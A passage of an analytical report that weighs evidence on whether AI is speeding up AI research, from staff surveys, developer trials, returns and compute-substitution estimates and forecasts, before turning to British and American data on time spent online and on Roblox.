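Cotra claims that doubling the pace of overall progress requires researchers to get much more than twice as much done. AI capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by what Anthropic has called "compute multipliers", the improvements in algorithms that get more out of the same chips, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth and compute still grows at its old rate. To double the total, algorithms must go from supplying 0.5 units of growth to 1.5, three times as much. If algorithms used to supply two thirds of the growth, they must now improve two and a half times as fast.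 Cotra widens this range to between two and three times, partly because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

Cotra also assumes that thinking and compute for experiments matter equally, which gives thinking a weight α of one half in the growth model described earlier. Progress then rises with the square root of the amount of thinking, so researchers must do four to nine times as much thinking to improve algorithms two to three times as fast. She suggests that the multiple may now be about ten, because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier discoveries. She compares this to a researcher who experiences ten days for every day that passes outside.

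The calculation is sound, but it magnifies any error in the starting figure. Assuming equal shares, and with no allowance for harder discoveries, researchers must do about 3 times as much for an overall acceleration of 1.4, about 8 times as much for 1.9, and about 21 times as much for 2.8. Cotra notes that a tenfold increase is close to the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report. Staff estimates have a weak record, which makes this agreement less reassuring.

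In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*, says the true uplift was probably somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the wording and developers are known to overestimate such gains. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. In April, Redwood thought a gain that large was very unlikely. In Cotra's model with equal shares, it would have made algorithms improve twice as fast and overall progress one and a half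 times as fast.

METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended larger samples and finer answer options. The March poll had a much larger sample, but it still depended on people guessing how they would have fared without tools they used all day.

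### Anthropic's own measurements

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines of code, not their quality.

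Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what eight times as much code implies for research. Assuming that new code is as good and as concise as the old, he found that researchers' uplift from coding agents was more than twofold in every standard economic model he tried. He notes that others at METR disagree. The effect on research depends on why people write more code. If every research project needs a fixed amount, eight times the code means eight times as many projects. But when code is easier to produce, people also write things they would once have skipped, and those extra lines are less valuable. In a simple model where coding always takes the same share of people's time, eight times the code multiplies research output by 8 raised to the power of that share. That is 2 if coding takes a third of the time and about 1.5 if it takes a fifth.

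Some of the extra code at Anthropic is work that people would have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, so nobody would have made them. The fixes are useful, but it would be wrong to count them as four years of research.

Anthropic also tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how wasteful the original code was, so the result does not mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times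 faster. Comparing the models with each other and with people is more informative. On this task, which has a fixed goal and measures success by speed, AI went from about a person's level to far beyond it in less than a year.

To test models' judgment, Anthropic collected 129 moments between January and March 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

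The researcher had chosen badly at these moments, so the comparison is tilted towards AI. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. If a share w of researchers' decisions are weak, the model wins 0.64w + 0.20(1 − w) of the time, so researchers still choose better overall unless w is above 68%. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that AI's judgment is improving, although a Claude model judged the comparisons throughout.

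### Trials with software developers

A randomised trial can avoid both guesswork and misleading counts. METR ran one between February and June 2025, randomly assigning experienced open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them faster. The trial took place before most of the progress described here, so it is now out of date as a measure of AI tools, but it is still the best reason to distrust surveys.

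METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but by February 2026 it had decided that the data were unreliable, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do any of their work without AI. If AI let half of all developers finish in half the time and did nothing for the other half, it would save 25% of their time on average. But if everyone in the first group refused to work without AI, only the second group would remain and the trial would show no saving. The new trial's result is therefore likely to be a lower bound on the true speed-up.

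The trial had two other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who was willing to take part. And some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to say how long they had spent on any one task. If a developer supervises three agents for an hour and records an hour for each, the data show three hours of work instead of one.

An unbiased trial of this kind may no longer be possible, because the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it. Even a perfect trial would measure only how much AI helps people who maintain open-source software. That would be weak evidence about whether an AI laboratory makes faster progress, because a laboratory also depends on chips and on choosing the right experiments.

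### Evidence from other companies and tests

OpenAI's account of its own research is broadly similar to Anthropic's. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day that its human researchers worked. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than such figures suggest, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

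The company released more detailed figures in November. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a model once it is trained. Some researchers' agents used up to $23,000 of compute a day, which would be about $5.8 million over 250 working days. Some of the uplift therefore comes from spending far more on each researcher, and the chips that run those agents can't run experiments at the same time.

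In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He compares the length of the tasks that agents complete inside the two companies with the length predicted from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He also finds that the length of the tasks agents can manage at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than predicted. This is a serious problem for arguments that infer faster research from faster benchmark progress, as METR's public argument does. It is less of a problem for the claim that AI helps at all, because a researcher can save a great deal of time by handing over many short tasks.

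The benchmark predictions that Naam criticises rely on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes successfully half the time. Anthropic says the time horizon now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed 90-minute tasks a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve-hour tasks a year after that. These examples from Anthropic don't show doubling getting faster, since there were about four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the second. Three models are too few to establish a trend, so evidence for a shorter doubling time has to come from the full set of models.

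In November, METR extended its tests with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The full title of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. Companies train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a computer can check the answer and hard when the task is to choose a research direction.

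The models did worse than people on one open-ended task, scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them, but he thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work. Anthropic described a similar weakness in June, saying that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still had large gaps in judgment when it had to choose goals.

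Even when a model's work passes automatic checks, it may not be good enough to use. SWE-bench, a widely used test, measures how well models fix real bugs in open-source software, and Anthropic says that models' scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. METR reports in one of its *Notes* that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass one version of the test.

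Counting discoveries avoids having to score answers. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush did this for METR in August 2026, using public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Their data end before OpenAI released mathematical results in October, so the mathematical record already needs updating. Of the three fields, algorithms is the closest to AI research. A surge in cybersecurity or mathematical discoveries could come from companies using more compute to look for bugs and proofs, without improving their models any faster.

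Revenue is even less direct evidence. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times. As Anthropic makes up more of the total, combined growth speeds up even if neither company's growth does.

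### Assistance and a closed loop

AI is very likely speeding up AI research. The evidence comes from two companies and several kinds of measurement, and the only clear evidence against it is an old trial with much weaker models. The size of the effect is much less certain. Besides a speedup, the recursive-improvement definition requires each gain to increase the capacity to make the next one.

METR's figure of 1.9 is a ratio of two rates, and it could result from either a single permanent jump in speed or the early stage of a process that keeps accelerating. If Anthropic's tools doubled its speed in October 2025 and never helped any further, it would make as much progress in three years as it previously would have made in six, but it would be no faster at the end of those three years than at the beginning. To distinguish a single jump from continuing acceleration, researchers would have to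 show that the rate keeps rising as each new model is put to use. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 doesn't show this, because it came from adding newer models to the same estimate rather than from measuring two separate periods.

A twofold speed-up is also possible with people still in charge, since a laboratory where they did half of the work at their old pace could run up to twice as fast. At both companies, people still direct the work. OpenAI says that its researchers set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to train a larger system. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

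Anthropic came closest to a closed loop with an experiment in April 2026. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers, after about a week of work. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings, and they closed 97% of the gap. This took 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models.

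To improve AI without people, AI would most need to take over writing the scoring rules, because it would have to judge its own successors. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Until that changes, AI may help a laboratory run twice as fast, but without its people the laboratory would soon have no reliable way to tell progress from failure.

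## Could the speed-up sustain itself?

AI could double a laboratory's speed once without causing it to keep accelerating. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can drive it without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Full automation does not guarantee this. A company could hand all its research to AI and still slow down if each improvement increased the difficulty of finding the next one by more than it increased the AI's ability to find it.

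Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a METR note also called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, chips and experiments. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Diminishing returns

Most fields need more and more researchers to keep progress steady, because people find the easy improvements first. The returns parameter, r, measures how strong this effect is for AI software. Researchers estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about 1.33 times a year and research staff about 1.24 times, which gives an r of 1.07. Ege Erdil and colleagues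 at Epoch AI estimated r from computer chess in 2024, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it from computer vision and language models in 2025. Tadepalli compares these results with Forethought's estimates.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
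| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |

Every range except Ho and Whitfill's for language models includes 1, so the data fit both an explosion and a slowdown. Tadepalli's figure counts only people as research effort. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold, or 1.72 doublings, a year. If chips account for half of past research, effort grew by 1.48 doublings a year, and r falls to 0.9.

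Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, are more optimistic about the returns. Their large group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after AI took over the research, and nothing else slowed the work, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

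Tadepalli objects that using a single r implausibly assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Under that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (how much work AI does per chip on tasks it can already perform) from capability (the share of research tasks it can perform at all). An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to people limit progress, and if it only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work.

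In Tadepalli's baseline, capability easily meets its condition, with returns of 3.45, while efficiency barely does, with the 1.07 in the table. The capability figure relies on METR's time horizons, which may exaggerate what AI can do in real laboratories, but it would have to fall by more than two thirds to change the result. In 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and come from the past. The simulations are more useful for showing that efficiency progress is important to measure, since an explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where it was slowest and in 85% of the fifth where it was fastest.

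Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how much a better model has to help its makers. They assume that r is 1, so doubling research effort doubles software efficiency once, which adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress accelerates only if those 4.5 points more than double research effort, which they calculate as an increase of about 15% per point. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had increased their output fourfold. That is 9% per point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Reaching the threshold would have required around a tenfold increase.

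This result is sensitive to the estimates used. If r is 1.89, the threshold drops to about 8%, and a true fourfold gain already exceeds it. But according to Todd, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the real gain was nearer 1.6-fold, which works out at only 3% a point. The gain from the next point also matters more than the average. Anthropic's staff have since spoken informally of a twelvefold gain. If their models had improved by seven more points by then, each of those points would have added about 17%, just over the original threshold. Staff estimates are too unreliable to show that Anthropic has crossed it, and extra output per person adds less to total research effort when chips are also scarce. But the recursive-improvement position does predict that the return per point will keep rising.

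Today's agents also run out of ideas faster than people do. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but can reach only the lower branches. METR researchers tested this by having an agent speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% of extra speed. The agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its gains nearly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run, and a better model may find improvements that this agent missed. For the loop to continue, each generation of agents has to find the improvements needed to build the next.

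### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI can match top researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of them. These AI researchers would also need chips to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. A careful researcher might choose ten promising experiments instead of running a hundred at random, but thinking can't replace experiments entirely.

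The table shows how a laboratory's research output changes if it multiplies the amount of thinking it does but keeps the same computing power. Thinking and computing power are equally important at the start.

| Thinking multiplied by | Elasticity 2.58 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 35 | 10 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 330 | 32 | 2.0 | 1 |

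When the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute limits output, however much thinking is added. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that an explosion at fixed compute would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improved. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

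They estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company uses 2.6% more compute per employee when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, the elasticity is 2.6. Their first model gave 2.58, so thinking could replace compute quite easily. Their second model counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, because a discovery about small models may not hold for big ones. It gave −0.10, which is impossible for an elasticity but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that thinking cannot replace such experiments at all.

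Both models use the same 27 observations. Compute became much cheaper, and companies bought far more of it per employee. This could mean that compute easily substitutes for labor. But the largest models also grew so quickly that each full-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages, so companies may have bought more compute because every experiment needed more.

The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the error would not matter, but if the true ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly distorted.

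The best reply to the compute objection is that AI might learn to get more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicted the full-sized result, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small models and that further research could improve these methods. That research could also fail, and they call the evidence on compute mixed.

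Some discoveries may also pay off only in large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for initial training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If training compute stopped growing, progress might therefore slow even with excellent researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the pattern may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Companies whose compute grew every year had little reason to search for algorithms that made the most of a fixed amount, but AI researchers short of chips would need such algorithms.

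Training also takes time, currently three months or more for some of the largest runs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that the length of a development cycle itself limits how fast gains can grow. If each gain leads to a gain 1.5 times as large in the next model, and a new model takes six months, gains can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however many researchers the company adds. Improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch would shorten the cycle, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible that way.

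### Knowing what counts as an improvement

More researchers and chips do not help if nobody can tell which changes are improvements. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a model trained only to reproduce its predecessor's output will at best become a perfect copy. If it drifts from its predecessor, nothing in the process makes the drift an improvement. If one family of models proposes the changes, sets the goals and judges the results, the models' outputs may become more consistent with each other without the models learning anything about the world.

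Their conclusion is narrower than a proof that such a loop is impossible. A loop needs some outside check, but this can be a proof checker, an experiment or a measurement, and need not involve a person. If the check is outside data, its share of the training data can even shrink. Suppose a model starts with some error, and each generation trains partly on accurate outside data and partly on its predecessor's output. If the outside share is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, after 99 generations it will be 1%, and only 1% of the original error will remain.

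Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, makes the more practical objection that AI has improved most at tasks whose answers a computer can check. He sees no reason to expect the same gains in choosing what to investigate. He compares an unsupervised loop to a microphone placed too near its speaker, where each pass amplifies the noise. In an experiment he describes, researchers gave AI agents the questions behind papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference in 2026 but not yet published. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work. The agents handled the engineering, but they responded poorly to feedback and kept going when an approach had plainly failed.

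This is better evidence about open-ended research than a benchmark score, and it fits METR's finding that models were poor at designing new tests of AI ability. Still, agents can check much of AI research by running tests. For example, they can find out within hours whether a change to the training code makes training faster. Salvaggio's objection is strongest for decisions that such tests cannot score, such as which abilities the next model should have.

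Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through "eureka!" moments. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is good at this kind of work. Genewein and colleagues agree that past gains in efficiency came largely from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Anthropic adds that even if Claude never develops good judgement, each person who has it can direct far more work than before.

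This reply shows that AI can speed up research a great deal without coming up with brilliant ideas. It is less convincing as a case that the speed-up could continue, because useful small changes to one design may run out before the next big idea arrives. If people still had to supply the big ideas, the long-run pace of research would depend on how quickly they did so.

Klainerman doubts that anyone can assemble a self-sustaining loop from parts that work separately. He compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory. Chemists have made many of a cell's components over seventy years, but reactions that succeed alone can fail when other compounds are present, and nobody has built a living cell from simple chemicals. The comparison is a fair warning that removing people altogether would be difficult. But AI companies start from a research process that already works and can replace its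 human parts one at a time, whereas chemists have to get everything working together from nothing.

The feedback loop might also sustain progress in some abilities but not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. A system could become far better at making training cheaper while hardly improving as a doctor or a manager. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It would satisfy the recursive-improvement definition, but people outside computing and mathematics might notice little of it.

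### Slow institutions and a fast laboratory

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

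Their argument is well supported for society at large. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives for a 2026 paper, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own most extreme scenario, in which more intelligence still cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or "hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates".

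A loop inside an AI company faces much less of this delay, because the company is the first user of its own new models and does not have to wait for hospitals or schools to reorganise. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

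Organisational limits could still slow AI developers. Anthropic found that human review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of its code. The supply of chips also depends on outside conditions. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and slow adoption by customers could reduce the money available for new ones. A software loop running on fixed compute could continue for a while under these conditions, but a loop that needs more chips every year could not.

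### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic describes three possible futures:

1. **The trend stalls.** Progress follows an S-curve, because judgement does not improve with more compute and data or because chips and electricity run short. Existing AI still spreads through the economy and changes it a good deal. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely.
2. **Efficiency gains compound.** AI does most of the development work, while people choose the directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks we are probably heading here.
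3. **AI builds its own successors.** People move mostly to oversight, and compute and the speed of finding more efficient algorithms determine the pace.

Anthropic sorts these scenarios mainly by how much of the work people still do, which does not tell us whether progress keeps accelerating. The third scenario could slow down if r were below 1. The second could accelerate for some time, and in Tadepalli's model it could accelerate indefinitely if the share of work left to people kept shrinking fast enough.

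Anthropic's opinion about which future is likely may also be influenced by its commercial interests. Scientific American notes that the company called for the option of a pause days after confidentially filing for a public offering, and quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl complaining about a "hype train". This is a reason to discount Anthropic's confidence that the trend will not stall. There is less reason to discount the argument about bottlenecks, because it makes the company's own product sound slower to change the world.

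### What forecasters expect

Forecasts quoted as predictions of an intelligence explosion are often about something else. In August 2025, METR published a pilot study that asked AI experts and superforecasters whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Thomas Kwa's estimate in a METR research note and the one by Jack Clark of Anthropic in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) are about automation, as is the first part of a prediction by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Salvaggio. Soon after Claude Mythos Preview appeared, Todd gave his own dates for an explosion.

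| Date | Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | AI experts in METR's pilot | Growth rate of effective compute triples by 2029 | 20% (median) |
| August 2025 | Superforecasters in METR's pilot | The same | 8% (median) |
| February 2026 | Kwa | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Todd | An intelligence explosion | 3–4 years on existing trends, 1–2 if they speed up |
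| May 2026 | Clark | An AI fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 | At least 60% |
| November 2026 | Patel | AI matches the best humans at AI research | A couple of months away |

The pilot included the most precise question about acceleration. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, tripling its growth rate would mean about a thousandfold a year. Growth that fast could come from a single jump, so even a correct "yes" would not show that the loop sustained itself. The answers are also more than a year old, and superforecasters have since proved too cautious about AI in general, so their 8% is probably too low now.

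Clark's figure is compatible with a low probability of an explosion. An AI could train its successor by 2028 but produce only a slightly better model, and the next step might take longer. Patel's forecast is the easiest to check because it comes due early in 2027. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. That requires abilities to spread well beyond AI research, and the narrow loop described above would not make them spread that far.

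### Telling a sustained loop from a single gain

A sustained loop has to continue across several generations of AI. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if each system helps build a successor that needs less effort for its next improvement, or improves more on the same budget, and this keeps happening. The most direct sign would be software doubling times that keep shrinking while compute grows at a constant rate. The table gives three invented examples, in months per doubling.

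| Doubling | One-off gain | Sustained loop | Growth spurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 8.3 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.9 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 5.8 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.8 | 14 |

The one-off gain looks the most impressive at first, and the sustained loop does not overtake it until the fifth doubling, which begins after 37 months. A growth spurt can also look like a sustained loop during the first three doublings. If two processes each use half of a model's compute and AI can improve only one of them, making that one ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.8, and making it a hundred times as efficient raises that factor only to 1.98. Progress speeds up while AI improves the first process, then stalls because the second still uses as much compute as before.

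Burtsev warns against inferring a self-sustaining loop from how fast benchmark scores rise. Fast progress may come from a large budget, and a loop that has only just become self-sustaining may be too weak to notice. Todd gives Mythos Preview as an example of the first problem. It cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was much larger, so part of its lead may have come from a jump in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat every few months.

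Anthropic calls better algorithms "compute multipliers." According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), apparently Anthropic's own, these multipliers "stack" and Claude may eventually discover them by itself. Two fourfold multipliers give a sixteenfold gain, but finding one fourfold multiplier a year produces exponential growth at a steady rate. Growth speeds up beyond that rate only if the multipliers get larger or arrive more often.

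Compute prices provide some evidence from outside the laboratories. Todd expects the price of compute to rise towards the value of the work that AI can do with it. Renting an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, cost about $2 an hour when he wrote, while American office workers earn about $50. Compute prices had usually fallen by around 30% a year, but they had just risen by 30% in four months. A lasting rise would be consistent with a loop in which AI labour becomes more valuable, but ordinary customer demand would also raise prices.

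Researchers may also need to look beyond a single company. In Burtsev's model, a value above 1 means gains grow from one cycle to the next. If two laboratories each have a value of 0.7, neither can sustain a loop alone. But if each also passes gains worth 0.5 to the other, through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs, the combined value is 1.2. METR's study of Anthropic could not have detected a loop between laboratories.

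Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With these figures for several successive models, outsiders could start to judge which column of the table fits. Anthropic removed the rate of algorithmic improvement, among other figures, from METR's public report.

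## Are people moving their time into virtual environments?

A singularity under the digital-life definition can happen only if ordinary people change their habits, however much AI advances. British adults already spend more than a quarter of their waking hours online, and their time online is still growing. But most people spend much less time in shared virtual worlds, and almost none in immersive virtual reality.

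### Time online

The newest British figures are in *From apps to AI search* (2025), by the communications regulator Ofcom, which reports that adults spent an average of four and a half hours a day online in 2025, ten minutes more than the year before. People aged 18 to 24 spent 6 hours 20 minutes a day online, and those aged 65 and over spent 3 hours 20 minutes, according to Ofcom figures cited by Mediaworks (2025), a marketing agency. Smartphones account for 77% of adults' time online.

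American figures are very different. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) interviewed about 6,100 people aged 15 and over about everything they had done the day before. In 2025 they spent an average of 37 minutes a day playing games or using a computer for leisure, up from 25 minutes in 2015. People aged 15 to 19 spent the most time, an hour and a half a day.

The sevenfold difference between the American and British figures for time spent online probably comes mostly from how researchers collect the data. The American survey records only a person's main activity, so half an hour of scrolling over lunch counts as eating, and a video call with a client counts as work. It also puts television in a separate category, and its 37 minutes include board games. Ofcom's British figure covers everything people do online, including checking a bus timetable. For the digital-life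 definition, the American method leaves out too much, while Ofcom's includes a lot that has little to do with living in a virtual environment.

People spend much of their time online watching video. Ofcom's full *Online Nations Report 2025* (2025) puts the average time on YouTube at 51 minutes a day, excluding viewing on television sets, up from 47 minutes in 2024. YouTube could therefore account for up to four of the ten minutes that British adults added to their time online. In the United States, television alone takes 2.6 hours a day, half of all leisure time. PPC Land's *VAB finds video holds 51% of US leisure time* (2026) reports that a trade body for video advertising analysed the same survey and found that video had taken more than half of leisure time for four years running. If watching a screen counted as living in a virtual environment, television would count too, and much of the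 move would have happened in the 1950s.

The American survey also offers some evidence on whether screens are replacing company. Time spent socializing and communicating fell from 41 minutes a day in 2015 to 35 minutes in 2025, while leisure time with games and computers rose by twice as much. The share of people who socialized at all on an average day fell from 38% to 30%. Those who did socialize spent about 117 minutes on it in 2025, compared with 108 minutes in 2015 (the average time divided by that share), so the decline came from fewer people socializing on any given day. Some people could be staying home with their screens, but an ageing population or more expensive restaurants could also explain the decline, and the survey data don't show which explanation is right. The survey also has no data for six weeks of autumn 2025, when a government shutdown stopped the interviews.

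If British adults kept adding ten minutes a year, they would reach eight hours, half of a 16-hour waking day, in 2046. People aged 18 to 24 would reach it in the mid-2030s. At the pace of the last decade, Americans' leisure time with games and computers would take almost 370 years to reach eight hours. But a one-year change is a weak basis for a forecast, and one international series suggests that time online may already have levelled off among heavier users. DataReportal, which compiles surveys of internet users aged 16 to 64 by the research firm GWI, has reported between six and seven hours a day for about a decade. The average was 6 hours 58 minutes in *Digital 2022* and 6 hours 38 minutes in *Digital 2025*. People estimate these hours themselves, and the surveys leave out anyone who isn't online, so the level is less reliable than the trend. Still, a 20-minute fall after the pandemic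 is hard to reconcile with a steady move into virtual environments.

### Time in shared virtual worlds

The best evidence that people are living part of their lives in virtual worlds comes from Roblox, a platform where users build games and play them together as avatars. Roblox's *Earnings call transcript* for the third quarter of 2025 reports 151.5 million daily users, 70% more than a year earlier, and 39.6 billion hours of use. According to *Roblox* (TSOH Investment Research, 2026), people spent about 135 billion hours on the platform over a year, compared with about 195 billion on Netflix. People therefore spent more than two thirds as much time on Roblox as on the largest streaming service, and almost all of their time on Roblox was on ordinary screens.

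The numbers then fell for three quarters in a row.

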